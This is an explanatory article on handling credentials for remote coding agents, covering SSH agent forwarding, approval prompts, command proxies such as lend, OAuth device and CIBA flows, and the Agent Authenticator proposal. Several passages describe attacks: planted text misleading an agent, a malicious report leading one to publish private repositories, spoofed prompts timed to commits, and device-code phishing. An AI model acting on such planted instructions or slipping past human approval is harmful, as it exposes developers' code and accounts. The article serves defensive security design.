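When Haack has only screen sharing and can't open an SSH connection, the workaround is to commit with `--no-gpg-sign` and sign the commits in a batch back at the desk. A git alias, `git sign-unpushed`, recreates each commit that isn't yet in the shared main branch, adds a signature and brings up a Touch ID prompt for each one.

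Recreating a commit changes its identifier, so developers should recreate commits before anyone else has them. This approach suits a coding agent that may commit on its own but has to leave the push to the developer. The signatures show that Haack was at the Mac when the batch ran, which may be hours after Claude Code made the changes. The delay leaves time to read the code before signing, but the alias doesn't require it.

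### The missing PIN dialog

If a USB security key requires user verification and has no fingerprint reader, someone has to type a PIN. When ssh uses the key directly, it prompts for the PIN in the terminal, but an SSH agent running in the background has no terminal for the prompt.

orsissimo, in *SSH Agent Forwarding with FIDO2 Keys*, describes what happens when such a key is plugged into a Mac and a virtual machine requests a signature through forwarding. The request reaches the Mac, the SSH agent can't ask for the PIN, and the virtual machine reports "agent refused operation". The message makes it look as if forwarding is broken, although the request arrived.

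The fix is to install ssh-askpass, a program that opens a dialog, on the machine with the security key, and to set two variables:

`SSH_ASKPASS=ssh-askpass`
`SSH_ASKPASS_REQUIRE=force`

The value `force` matters on a Mac because OpenSSH normally opens a dialog only if another variable indicates that a graphical display is available, and macOS usually doesn't set that variable. The SSH agent opens the dialog, so it needs these settings in its own environment. Setting them in a shell has no effect on an agent that is already running. Once the agent has the settings, a commit on the virtual machine opens the PIN dialog on the Mac. The developer types the PIN and touches the key, and the signature goes back to the virtual machine without the PIN crossing the network.

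The bug report on Launchpad describes this failure on a single computer, so forwarding doesn't cause it. Someone who tried to reproduce the failure couldn't, and suspected that the reporter's model of security key was the cause. That tester had a YubiKey Bio, which has a fingerprint reader and so probably didn't need a PIN. Security keys with fingerprint readers may therefore avoid the dialog.

Since version 10.5, OpenSSH (2026) has let developers clear the `verify-required` flag in an existing key file, but this is unlikely to help, because the authenticator enforces the requirement too.

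### Who can send requests, and what the prompt shows

Haack considers forwarding safe in this setup because Haack owns the Mac, the connection runs over a private network and every request needs biometric approval. Haack wouldn't forward an SSH agent to a shared server, where anyone with root access could send requests to it. The IETF also advises against this. Its SSH agent protocol has no authentication of its own, so any program that can connect to the agent can usually request signatures.

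A coding agent doesn't need root access to use the socket, because it normally runs under the developer's account. Any malicious package it installs can use the socket too. When the socket has a fixed path, these programs don't have to search for it. OpenSSH's manual recommends a jump host as a safer alternative, in which the laptop logs in to the final server through the intermediate one. That works for someone typing on the laptop, but a coding agent needs its signatures on the remote machine.

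The approval prompt is therefore the main protection, but it gives little information about the request. 1Password's prompt shows which application requested use of the key. With forwarding, this is the terminal or editor the developer connected through, because the laptop's own ssh delivers the request. The prompt looks the same whether the request came from the coding agent's commit or from a malicious script on the Mac.

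An SSH agent can work out somewhat more than this. Bitwarden's *SSH Agent* describes how another password manager's desktop app reads the label inside a signature request and passes it to the prompt, which can then distinguish a git signature from a login. The app also detects forwarded connections. A login request contains the account name and may contain the server's cryptographic key, but not the server's name, which the SSH agent would have to look up in the developer's list of known servers.

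For a commit, no prompt on the laptop could show the changed code, because the request contains only a digest and the files are on the remote machine. A developer who wants to know what they are signing has to review the changes there before signing.

Miller writes that confirmation prompts are fairly easy to abuse if the attacker knows when the user is likely to be making SSH connections, and that security keys offer only a little more defence. Coding agents make the timing easy to predict. A malicious program on the same machine can watch for `git commit` and send its own request at the same time. The developer sees two prompts instead of one and may assume that the coding agent made two commits.

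### How much one approval covers

Haack's assurance that every signature needs an approval also depends on settings. The developer must select Secretive's "Requires Authentication" option when creating the key and can't change it later. If it's off, the Secure Enclave signs for any program running under the developer's account without asking. Even if it's on, the prompt offers to keep the approval active for a period, during which any program that can reach the socket gets signatures without a prompt. Haack advises keeping that period short. According to Secretive's README, the app shows a notification whenever a program uses a key, so the developer may find out afterwards.

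According to 1Password, its default setting requires one approval per key and application, and that approval covers everything the application starts. If the developer approves a `git pull` in a terminal, the following `git push` needs no approval. With forwarding, one approval covers the whole editor or terminal app on the laptop and every process under the same account on the remote machine. Approving the coding agent's first commit therefore also approves its later commits, its pushes with the same key and any request from other programs in that account. Using a different key still brings up a new prompt.

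These approvals last until 1Password locks, unless the user chooses to keep them until the app quits or for 4, 12 or 24 hours. An approval set for a number of hours survives locking, so the user only has to unlock the app to use the key again. The prompt also has a checkbox that approves the key for all applications.

The strictest setting requires approval for each new request. If a coding agent makes twelve commits and one push with the same key, the developer sees thirteen prompts instead of one. Only this setting limits a 1Password approval to a single signature, but it also produces the kind of long run of prompts that people stop reading.

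A forwarded request may not bring up a prompt. 1Password holds back requests from applications that aren't in the foreground and shows a dot on its menu-bar icon instead, because editors often contact the hosting service on their own. A developer who is reading email while the coding agent works may miss the dot, and the commit will wait or fail even though the request reached the right device.

### OpenSSH's restrictions

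The SSH agent in OpenSSH can limit how a forwarded key is used. The simplest way is for the developer to load the key with `ssh-add -c`, which makes the SSH agent open a confirmation dialog before every signature. This works with any remote server because the server isn't involved, but Miller concedes that the dialog doesn't show where the request came from or which server the login is for.

OpenSSH 8.9 added two mechanisms in 2022 that deal with the origin and destination of signature requests. In session binding, the laptop's ssh sends the SSH agent a message for each new connection. The message contains the remote server's public host key, an identifier for the SSH session, the server's signature over that identifier and a flag showing whether the connection is for forwarding. The SSH agent checks the signature and can then tell a request that came through the Mac at home from one that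 started on the laptop.

Destination constraints use this information to refuse requests. A developer could load a login key with this command:

`ssh-add -h home-mac -h "home-mac>git@github.com" ~/.ssh/login_key`

The key now works for logins from the laptop to the Mac, and through the Mac to GitHub as the user `git`. If a misled coding agent tried to use it to log in to a production server, the SSH agent would refuse. This requires the data to be signed in the login request to include the destination's host key. A compromised Mac can still use the key for logins to GitHub and can pass its access on to other machines, but it can't disguise a different server as GitHub.

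The constraint applies to servers and accounts, not to repositories, so the coding agent can still reach every repository that the developer's GitHub account can.

| Measure | What it stops | What must support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation for each use | Signatures without a prompt | The developer's SSH agent |
| Session binding | Forwarded requests passing as local ones | The SSH agent and ssh on the developer's device |
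| Destination constraints | Logins to servers or accounts that the developer hasn't listed | The SSH agent, ssh-add and ssh on the developer's device; ssh on the remote machine; the server it logs in to |
| Sockets in `~/.ssh/agent` | Use of keys by sandboxed programs that can reach `/tmp` but not the home directory | The SSH server on the remote machine, from version 10.1 |

The server requirement for destination constraints is the hardest to meet. The hosting service must support the newer login method. Otherwise, the SSH agent refuses the forwarded login, and the coding agent can't push. The Mac's own SSH server doesn't need the method, because the laptop connects to it directly. Before running the command, the developer also needs the host keys of the Mac and the hosting service in the laptop's list of known servers.

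Commits are a bigger obstacle. According to Miller's 2022 description, git can't sign commits using a key with destination constraints, because such a key can't make signatures through ssh-keygen. A commit has no destination for the SSH agent to check. Miller suggests a later version might allow a forwarded key to be used only for git signatures, but the SSH agent would then have to trust every machine along the route.

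A developer can work around this by using a key with destination constraints for logins and a separate key without them for signing commits. The developer registers the commit key with the hosting service only for signing, so it can't log in there. A misled coding agent could still request a signature on a bad commit, so the commit key should require a touch or confirmation for each signature.

Developers also can't combine these constraints with the prompts in Secretive and 1Password. A constraint is set while adding a key to an SSH agent, and neither app has this step. 1Password makes the keys in its vault available automatically, and Secretive creates its keys inside the Secure Enclave. Developers have to choose between those apps and OpenSSH's own SSH agent, which can use a USB security key and enforce destination constraints on it.

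Before version 10.5, released in August 2026, a flaw in OpenSSH's SSH agent could let remote programs use keys whose destination constraints should have prevented it. The agent refused session-binding messages while the user had it locked with a passphrase, so it could treat a forwarded connection as local. Debian lists the flaw as CVE-2026-73281.

Two similar faults in Go's SSH agent library became public in May 2026. According to OSV's *GO-2026-5005* (2026), the library's built-in key store accepted keys marked for confirmation and then signed without requesting confirmation. OSV's *GO-2026-5006* (2026) reports that the library dropped destination constraints when a program used it to add a key to a remote SSH agent, which left the key unrestricted there. In both cases the developer saw no error. Developers can test a constraint by trying a forbidden login from the remote machine. The SSH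 agent should refuse the login without showing a prompt.

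## Running the command that needs the credential on the developer's machine

A forwarded SSH agent can only sign, and coding agents often need other kinds of credential. To find out why a build failed, for example, a coding agent usually runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which logs in with a token rather than an SSH key. If the developer copies the token to the remote machine, every process that can read the token file can use it. The developer can instead keep the token on the laptop and run `gh` there. The coding agent sends the laptop a whole command, the developer approves it, and only the output goes back.

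The tool lend works this way. *Running coding agents without handing them my credentials*, by lend's developer, antonio (2026), describes running several coding agents at once on disposable virtual machines (VMs). The SSH keys, the 1Password vault and the programs logged in to GitHub and cloud services all stay on antonio's Mac.

### Commands sent through the SSH agent's socket

lend is a proxy that sits in front of the SSH agent on the laptop. antonio forwards lend's socket to the VM instead of the SSH agent's own. Git and ssh on the VM send signature requests as usual, and lend passes the ones it allows to the original SSH agent.

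Commands use the same socket but a different type of message. The IETF's SSH agent protocol reserves message number 27 for extensions, and each such message contains the extension's name followed by its data. The SSH server on the VM only relays these bytes, so it needs no changes. If the developer forwarded an ordinary SSH agent by mistake, that agent would answer the command request with a failure message, but signing would still work.

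A policy file on the laptop lists what the VM may request, and lend denies everything else. antonio's policy lists one program, `/opt/homebrew/bin/gh`, and one SSH key, and requires Touch ID for both. A rule can also specify a command's first arguments. For example, `["pr", "view"]` would let a coding agent read pull requests but not merge them.

### One request from start to finish

antonio's example is a request for the description of lend's own repository:

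1. On the laptop, antonio runs `lend ssh --config ./policy.json -- agent-vm`. This connects to the VM and starts a proxy that lasts as long as the connection.
2. antonio asks Claude Code on the VM for the description. Claude Code calls `run_local_command`, a tool that lend provides through MCP, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The call contains the command `gh repo view` and a reason, which lend requires.
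3. lend's program on the VM sends the request through the forwarded socket to the laptop.
4. The proxy on the laptop finds `gh` in the policy and opens a dialog on the Mac's screen.
5. antonio reads the dialog and touches the fingerprint reader.
6. `gh` runs on the laptop and contacts GitHub with antonio's login.
7. The output, any error messages and the exit code go back to the VM, where Claude Code prints the description.

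A script can make the same request without MCP by running `lend exec` on the VM.

GitHub can't verify that anyone touched the reader in step 5, because an ordinary token has no presence bit. Only lend enforces the fingerprint requirement, and only for requests that come through its socket. Malware on the laptop could run `gh` directly without triggering a prompt.

### What the approver sees

Some signature prompts identify the requesting process and the key but don't show what will be signed. One example is the Touch ID message in bwx, a command-line tool with its own SSH agent.

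lend's dialog shows the full path of the program, every argument and the directory on the laptop where the command will run. These details describe what the laptop is about to do, so the VM can't misstate them. The dialog also shows the reason for the request and the calling process's description of itself. Both come from the VM, so lend marks them as unverified, and neither can change what the policy allows.

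Developers who run several coding agents have the most to gain from detailed approval prompts. In *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, Kovyrin (2026) writes that a 1Password prompt made sense when one command ran in one terminal, but meant nothing with many coding agents working in parallel. Kovyrin built Agent Secret, a macOS tool that shows the command, its directory, the 1Password account and the exact secrets requested. After approval, it gives the secrets only to that command. Kovyrin's team has used the tool daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days. Sometimes a request was the first sign that a coding agent was about to do something Kovyrin hadn't intended.

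The stated reason helps the developer spot honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence against an attack, because a coding agent misled by planted text may still give a plausible reason. The developer has to check the command itself, and people often miss dangerous ones. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

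The game isn't a good measure of error rates at work, because about a third of its commands were threats and the players knew it was a test. Developers at work have more time to decide, but they see far fewer threats, which could make them less careful. Still, the results suggest that showing the full command isn't enough to make approval reliable.

### Pushing files that are on the remote machine

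`gh repo view` works well on the laptop because everything it needs is on GitHub. Running `git push` there would push whatever was in the laptop's copy of the repository, while the coding agent's commits are on the VM.

For commits and pushes, lend therefore falls back on forwarding signature requests. The SSH rule in antonio's policy specifies a key and an approval method but not a repository, so an approved login gives as much access as it would with ordinary forwarding.

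*The Case For Secure Delegation* (Kogan, Stern and colleagues, 2017) proposes Guardian Agent, an older research prototype from Stanford that deals with this problem differently. The project's documentation (Guardian Agent, 2020) calls an ordinary forwarded signature a "blank check". Like lend, Guardian Agent uses an extension to the SSH agent protocol. It shows the user which machine made the request, which server that machine would connect to and what it would do there.

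If the user approves, the remote machine opens a connection to the server and tunnels it back to the laptop. The laptop logs in, starts the approved command on the server and tells the server to accept no more sessions on that connection. It then hands the connection to the remote machine, which sends its files directly to the server.

With git, the command sent to the server includes the repository's name and shows whether the operation is a push or a pull. Guardian Agent can therefore limit a coding agent to pushing to one repository, even though the commits are on the remote machine. This works only if the server supports the message that blocks further sessions. According to the 2020 documentation, GitLab appeared to support it but GitHub and Bitbucket didn't. On those two services, Guardian Agent could check the machine and the server but not the command.

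### shed's narrower requests

shed is a project that runs development environments in small virtual machines. Its broker passes credential requests from each VM to the developer's Mac, but the VM can't request an arbitrary command. According to shed's *Architecture*, an SSH signing request contains only the data to sign and a reference to the public key. The Mac usually hands it to the developer's existing SSH agent, such as Secretive or 1Password. If there isn't one, the broker reads key files from the disk.

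According to shed's *SSH Agent* page, listing the available keys never requires Touch ID, and the developer can choose whether signing does. This distinction is reasonable because the list contains only public keys. But shed's *Configuration* lists no Touch ID as the default for signing, so a developer who keeps that default and has no other SSH agent gets signatures without any prompt. If the developer turns Touch ID on, one approval covers a session for four hours by default. The developer has to select `per-request` to approve each signature.

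shed also has a newer desktop app for approvals. shed's *Credential approvals* lists choices that range from allowing a VM permanently to asking every time, including a temporary approval that lasts two hours by default. For AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and for Docker registries, which store container images, the app has only a switch that allows or denies all requests.

The replies to these requests differ in how much harm they could do if the coding agent leaked them:

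| Request | Approval | What goes back to the VM |
|---|---|---|
| lend: `gh repo view` | Touch ID under antonio's policy | The command's output and exit code |
| shed: SSH signature | None by default; Touch ID is optional | A signature |
| shed: AWS access | No prompt for each request | A token that works for one hour |
| shed: Docker registry login | No prompt for each request; the developer lists the permitted registries | The registry's token or password |

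shed's *Security Posture* recommends Touch ID and rate limits in case an attacker who controls the VM requests arbitrary SSH signatures. The broker also keeps a log on the Mac that records whether each operation had a fresh Touch ID approval, an earlier one that still applied, or none. The developer can use it to find signatures that nobody approved. For Docker, the broker limits which credentials reach the VM, but the ones it sends are as easy to steal as any other secret there.

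### Output that contains secrets

lend's design has a similar weakness, because a command's output can contain the credential that the laptop was supposed to protect. `gh auth token` prints the token that `gh` uses to log in. antonio's policy allows `gh` with any arguments, so one careless touch could send that token to the VM, and later uses of it would need no approval.

The developer can prevent this by allowing only `gh` commands that start with `repo view` or `pr view`, which blocks `gh auth token`. The coding agent could still use the two allowed commands to read from any repository the developer's login can reach, and a private repository's README or a pull request may contain confidential information. lend's dialog would show the repository's name if it was among the arguments, so the developer could still refuse.

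### Commands that do more than their names suggest

A coding agent could also use `gh` to run other software on the laptop. `gh extension install` downloads an add-on from a GitHub repository, and a later `gh` command runs it. Under antonio's policy, a misled agent could request both commands, and each would appear in the dialog as a call to the permitted program. If antonio approved them, the add-on would run under antonio's account.

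That would be worse than the same mistake on the VM, which antonio can throw away. Brightwave's *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* describes this trade-off from the perspective of a company whose AI systems normally run in disposable containers without real credentials. When such a system works on a customer's laptop instead, an attack can do damage outside the container.

Some commands depend on files that the dialog doesn't show. Kovyrin's example for Agent Secret is `terraform plan`, which compares a project's configuration files with the cloud services it manages. Those files can make Terraform run other programs during the comparison. If the coding agent has edited them, the developer may see the expected command, directory and secret, then approve code they haven't read. When the laptop has its own copy of the files, lend reduces this risk because the coding agent can't edit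 that copy directly. The safest commands to allow are ones whose effects the developer can work out from the arguments alone.

### When the laptop is asleep or nobody answers

The laptop has to be awake, connected and near someone who can touch its fingerprint reader. When the SSH connection ends, the coding agent keeps running on the VM, but its next request for `gh` fails.

After reconnecting, antonio uses a fixed socket path like the one in Haack's setup. The login script first waits up to one second for lend to respond on the new socket, whereas Haack's script checks only that the socket exists. This makes a coding agent less likely to end up with a dead connection, but someone still has to supply the touch.

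shed's time limits leave little room for an absent developer. Its SSH documentation gives credential requests three seconds before they fail, which is barely enough time to notice a Touch ID prompt. The resulting error suggests that the broker on the Mac isn't running, even though the developer may simply not have answered. The desktop app allows 25 seconds by default and then denies the request. The program in the VM has to wait at least as long, or git will report a failure while the approval is still on the screen.

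antonio can already answer a coding agent's questions away from the desk, using a phone app called Ovis that sends a notification when one needs attention. A request for `gh` under antonio's policy still opens a Touch ID dialog on the Mac.

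## Approving an action later or from another device

Forwarding a signature request or sending a command through lend requires an open connection between the remote machine and the developer's laptop. Without one, a coding agent can leave its request on a server that both it and the developer can reach, and the developer can answer later from a phone or any other device with a browser.

Two published standards work this way. Both extend OAuth, the usual method for giving a program limited access to someone's account without revealing the password. The service that holds the account runs an authorization server, which collects the developer's approval and issues a token to the program. Neither produces an SSH signature, so neither can sign a commit. But if the hosting service supports one of them, the coding agent may be able to use the token to push over HTTPS.

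### Entering a code in a browser

Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, describe a flow for smart TVs and printers, which can contact a server but have no convenient keyboard or browser. A coding agent on a remote machine has a similar problem, because the developer's browser is somewhere else. A login would go like this:

1. The coding agent runs a login command, which sends the authorization server its own identifier and usually a description of the access it needs.
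2. The server returns a web address, a short user code such as `WDJB-MJHT` and a long device code. The device code stays on the remote machine.
3. The coding agent sends the developer the address and the user code, for example in a chat message.
4. The developer opens the address on a phone, logs in and types the user code. The server describes the request, and the developer approves or refuses it.
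5. Meanwhile, the login command contacts the server every five seconds with the device code. After the approval, the server replies with an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens without another approval.

The developer may use a fingerprint or a security key to log in at step 4, so the flow can include a presence check. That check covers only the login, so the coding agent can use the token later without another one. With a refresh token, the agent may keep its access long after the developer has forgotten about the request.

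The server sets how long the codes last, which is 30 minutes in the standard's example. Once they expire, the login command receives the error `expired_token`. If the user refuses the request, the error is `access_denied`. A program may request new codes after a timeout, but Denniss and colleagues recommend waiting for the user first. Repeatedly requesting codes overnight, as an unattended coding agent might, would go against that recommendation.

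### Sending a prompt to the developer

The second standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), does not use a code. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) requires the program to prove that it is a registered client of the server and to identify the person whose approval it needs, for example by email address. The server immediately returns an identifier for the request, then contacts the developer, typically through a notification on their phone.

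After the approval, the program receives an access token, an ID token that identifies the person who approved, and sometimes a refresh token. The program can check repeatedly for the tokens, as in the device flow, or the server can send a message to a web address that the program's operator registered earlier. A provider of cloud agents could use that message to wake a paused session.

The request can include a binding message, a short text such as `W4SCT` that appears on both devices so that the person can check that the two match. This suits the standard's examples, such as a customer in a bank branch or a shopper at a payment terminal, because the person can see both screens. A developer who is away can't see the coding agent's terminal, so they can compare the message only if the agent also sends it to them another way.

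As an optional defence against unwanted prompts, CIBA lets the server require a secret code that the program must collect from the user for every request and must not store. This works badly for a coding agent running overnight, because nobody is there to provide the code. Fernandez and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement for programs that have already established who the user is.

In the standard's example, a CIBA request expires after two minutes. The program can ask for longer, but the server decides. If the developer answers too late, the program has to send a new request.

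### Pausing and resuming Dosu's login

A login command that waits for half an hour is awkward for a coding agent. Dolezal (2026), in *How to design a CLI login flow for coding agents*, explains that agents work in turns, running a command, reading its output and then replying to the user. A command that keeps running blocks the terminal just when the agent needs to send the developer a link.

Dolezal works at Dosu, a developer-tools company that split its login into two commands. The login uses Dosu's own protocol, which borrows the separation between request and approval from the device flow.

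The first command, `dosu login --request --json`, creates a pending login on Dosu's server, prints a random string called a ticket and exits. The output also contains a link for the developer, the exact command to run later and an instruction in plain English to wait until the developer confirms. The coding agent sends the link and ends its turn, and no process has to stay running.

The link opens a page titled "Authorize Dosu CLI". Nothing changes until the developer clicks the button on that page. Dosu's server then creates a session for the command-line program, separate from the developer's browser session.

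When the developer replies, the coding agent runs `dosu login --check` in a new process, passing it the ticket. The server returns `pending`, `expired` or `authenticated`. It deletes the ticket when it sends the session, so the ticket works only once. A late click doesn't extend the ten-minute limit.

Dosu's setup command handles a longer task in the same way. When it needs a login, it prints the status `need_user_action` and a command that will finish the remaining steps, then exits without an error code. The coding agent can therefore tell that it should ask the developer rather than retry, which it can't tell from an SSH agent's "agent refused operation" message.

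| | Device authorization flow | CIBA | Dosu's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the request reaches the developer | The coding agent passes on an address and a code | The server sends a prompt | The coding agent passes on a link |
| What the developer does | Logs in, types the code and approves | Logs in if necessary and approves | Logs in if necessary and clicks a button |
| What the program receives | An access token and sometimes a refresh token | An ID token, an access token and sometimes a refresh token | A session for Dosu's program |
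| Time limit | 30 minutes in the standard's example | 2 minutes in the standard's example | 10 minutes |

Dosu's link is simpler than a code but lacks one protection. In the device flow, the developer handles the user code, and only the device code can collect the token. Dosu uses the same ticket in the link and to collect the session, so anyone who reads the link in a shared chat could wait for the developer to click and then try to collect the session before the coding agent does.

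### Device-code phishing

A more serious problem is that an attacker can start the device flow too. The attacker requests a code from the real server and sends it to a victim with a plausible story. The victim opens the genuine login page, passes every security check and types the code. The server then gives the token to the attacker's waiting program.

A security key doesn't prevent this attack, because it stops people from logging in to a fake website and here the website is real. Denniss and colleagues warned about the attack in 2019 and recommended that servers ask users to confirm that they have the requesting device in their possession. That question makes sense for a TV in the living room, but a developer using a cloud agent would have to answer no even to a legitimate request, because the agent runs on a machine somewhere else.

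Criminals now sell the attack as a service. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a leading service that combined AI-assisted messages with automated infrastructure, and reports that Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September. EvilTokens exploited Microsoft's legitimate login process, so attackers didn't need a conventional fake login page (Sandle, 2026, *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service after thousands of accounts targeted*).

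The attacks continued after the disruption. ThreatRoundup's *Payment Lures Trick Microsoft 365 Users Into Typing the Attacker’s Code* (2026) reports that the security firm Hornetsecurity saw a new wave in November, with codes on fake document-sharing pages. Another firm, Huntress, traced a single operation that month in which attackers used stolen tokens to register 468 fake Windows devices to 326 accounts at 305 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). Resetting a victim's password didn't remove the attackers' access, which came from the registered device, so an administrator had to delete the device.

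These figures show that many people approve a request that someone else started, though they come from office accounts and don't show what share of recipients refused. Developers who use coding agents may be easier to fool, because they receive messages with a link and a code as part of their normal work. An attacker could put a code in a bug report with instructions to pass it on, and a coding agent that followed them would deliver the code in the same chat as its genuine requests.

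### The missing link between the two devices

With agent forwarding, a request reaches the laptop through a connection the developer opened, so it at least comes from a machine the developer chose. In the device flow, only the user code connects the program holding the device code to the person using the browser, and anyone can pass that user code on.

*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, IETF, August 2026) describes the channel between the two devices as unauthenticated. The devices have no technical way to verify each other, so the protocol relies on the user to judge where a request came from.

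CIBA is less exposed because there is no code to pass on, and the server accepts requests only from registered programs. But an attacker who can use such a program and knows the victim's identifier can still trigger prompts. In one of Kasselman and colleagues' examples, the attacker sends a stream of requests while an administrator sleeps. The administrator wakes up, tries to stop the notifications and accidentally approves one. Coding agents that work at night would make a prompt at 3 a.m. look more normal.

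Their preferred protection is to check that the two devices are close together. FIDO's cross-device login does this over Bluetooth when someone uses a phone to log in on a nearby computer. This check can't help when a developer at home has to approve an action remotely because the coding agent runs in a distant data centre.

Other measures still work at a distance, and Kasselman and colleagues describe the limits of each:

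- The server can accept requests only from machines that the developer or employer registered beforehand. An attacker who takes over one of those machines can still start requests from it.
- It can issue tokens with narrow permissions and short lifetimes. This reduces the damage, but a refresh token can keep the access going.
- It can tie a token to a cryptographic key on the requesting machine, so that a thief can't use the token elsewhere. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls that machine.
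- The approval page can show who started the request, why, and what will happen next. It can also make refusing as easy as approving. Better information alone is unlikely to be enough.

They advise against the device flow for sensitive or business-critical resources, and permission to change a company's source code would often qualify. CIBA with registered machines is therefore the better choice for a coding agent if the hosting service offers it.

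### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes tying an approval to both the requesting machine and the requested action. Ganesan published the design in November but hasn't built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

The proposal builds on passkeys, the FIDO credentials people use to log in to websites with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Because a passkey requires a gesture for every login, Ganesan gives the coding agent's machine a separate hardware-protected key for each service. The developer uses a passkey to approve what those keys may do.

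A background program, the Agent Authenticator, controls the keys. It runs outside the coding agent's account or sandbox and signs only for processes it launched. The language model can request an action, but it can't set the service address that goes into the signature. The software that runs the coding agent takes that address from the live encrypted connection, much as a browser does when a person uses a passkey.

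The developer sets the limits in a signed statement called a mandate. Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to push to one repository for a week but also wants to approve every package release. The mandate would contain:

- a fingerprint of the coding agent's public key for each service
- the permitted services, here the hosting service and the package registry
- the permitted actions, here pushing to one repository and publishing one package
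- the actions that need fresh approval, here publishing
- an expiry date one week away
- the minimum level of protection for the keys, and whether the coding agent may pass some of its authority to another one

The developer reads a plain-language version of the mandate on the laptop or a phone and signs the mandate with a passkey. Websites normally send a passkey a random challenge to sign. Here the challenge is the mandate's hash, so existing passkeys would work without modification.

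For each request to a service, the Agent Authenticator signs a record called AgentData. It has the same role as the 69 bytes that a security key signs for SSH, but it contains more information about the action:

| | SSH signature from a security key | AgentData |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A label, normally "ssh:" | The service's identifier and web address |
| Protection against reuse | A connection identifier for logins, and a counter | The service's one-time challenge, and a counter |
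| Action | A commit's digest, or a login with no repository | The action that the coding agent wants to perform |
| Source of authority | Possession of the key | The mandate's hash |
| Protection of the key | Not included | An assurance level from 0 (software) to 3 (isolated hardware that also protects the coding agent's code) |
| Flags | User presence and user verification | `mb` and `ha` |

The `mb` flag means that the coding agent is acting within its mandate. The `ha` flag means that a person approved this specific action. A routine push would have `mb` set but not `ha`, which would indicate to the hosting service that nobody had approved that push individually.

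Publishing the package would require step-up approval, a fresh human approval for one high-risk action in an otherwise unattended task:

1. The coding agent asks to publish version 2.4.
2. The Agent Authenticator finds publishing on the mandate's list of actions that need approval. It sends a summary to the developer's phone.
3. The developer approves with a passkey, which signs the hash of the AgentData.
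4. The Agent Authenticator sends the package registry its own signature and the developer's.
5. The registry checks both signatures, the mandate, the challenge and the counter. It then issues a short-lived token that works only with the coding agent's key.

The registry doesn't have to rely on the `ha` flag alone, because the passkey's signature comes with it. The signature covers the action, the one-time challenge and the coding agent's credential, so nobody can reuse it for version 2.5 or from another machine. This restores much of the link that the device flow loses.

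Signing the mandate is now the most sensitive step. If an attacker persuaded the developer to sign a mandate for the attacker's own machine, later requests from that machine would pass the same checks. Evidence that the key is in secure hardware wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't show whose hardware it is.

The design also doesn't specify how long an approval may take. A service accepts only a fresh challenge, so the registry might reject a request that the developer approved hours later. The coding agent would then need a new challenge, which the old approval wouldn't match.

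### Ganesan's assessment of past incidents

Ganesan examines five attacks from 2025 and 2026 and expects that the design would have blocked three and contained two. These are qualitative judgments based on incident reports, not test results.

Ganesan expects the design to block attacks including the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. The argument is strong where it relies on keys that can't leave the machine. It also relies on a person approving each release, which helps only if maintainers refuse prompts they didn't expect. Wauters's game gives reason to doubt that they always would. Ganesan acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue and calls for user studies.

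In another case, a coding agent read a malicious report in a public repository and then published the contents of private ones. Ganesan rates this attack as contained because a mandate could limit the agent to named repositories. An attacker could still misuse any repository on the list.

The design also needs cooperation from services. For git over SSH, hosting services would have to accept a new type of key and enforce the mandate's limit on repositories after the login. For services that don't support the design, the Agent Authenticator could obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the language model.

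### Keys that stop working when the developer leaves

Ganesan's mandate lets a coding agent continue while the developer is away. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, who work at the security company WinMagic, submitted the draft to the IETF as individuals, and it is not a standard.

One proposal is a hardware key that works only while certain conditions hold, such as approved software running on the machine. For a coding agent on the developer's own laptop, the conditions would include the developer's verified presence. If the laptop detected that the developer had left, the agent's next attempt to use the key would fail, without a server having to revoke anything.

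The failure would affect only the next use of the key. A connection the coding agent had already opened would stay open unless the service closed it or limited its duration. This matters for SSH, where several sessions can share one login.

A coding agent running remotely would receive a temporary permission for one request, tied to a hardware key on the agent's own machine. The developer would need to give permission in advance for work done while they are away. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues treat advance permission as an exception to minimise, because it is weaker and more like an ordinary token while it lasts. Under their approach, advance permission for a whole week would be hard to justify.

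*Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), a draft from August, applies the idea to OAuth. The key again disappears when the user or machine, the platform or the local policy no longer meets the conditions. This makes sense for a coding agent that helps someone at a desk, but during a nightly job the key would normally be unavailable.

### The cost of waiting for approval

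Asking the developer to approve each action is safer than getting broad permission in advance, but the waits can delay a task by hours. Suppose a task needs six approvals, one after another, and the developer checks for requests every 90 minutes. A request that arrives at a random moment waits 45 minutes on average, so six requests would wait an average of 4.5 hours in total. If the coding agent could put all six actions into one request, the average delay would be 45 minutes.

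The example assumes that:

- the developer checks at regular intervals, including at night if the task runs then
- each request is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks
- the coding agent can't do other useful work while it waits
- the developer answers at once and approves everything
- requests don't expire before the developer sees them

The second assumption is often too optimistic. If the agent works for only five minutes between approvals, each new request arrives just after the developer has stopped looking. The first request still waits 45 minutes on average, but the other five wait 85 minutes each, for a total of nearly eight hours. A developer who stayed for half an hour after the first approval could answer the others as they arrived.

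Irregular checks also make the delay longer. If the developer looks at completely random times that average 90 minutes apart, a request is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, so the average wait is 90 minutes and six approvals take nine hours. Phone notifications would shorten the delay if the developer notices them and is free to respond.

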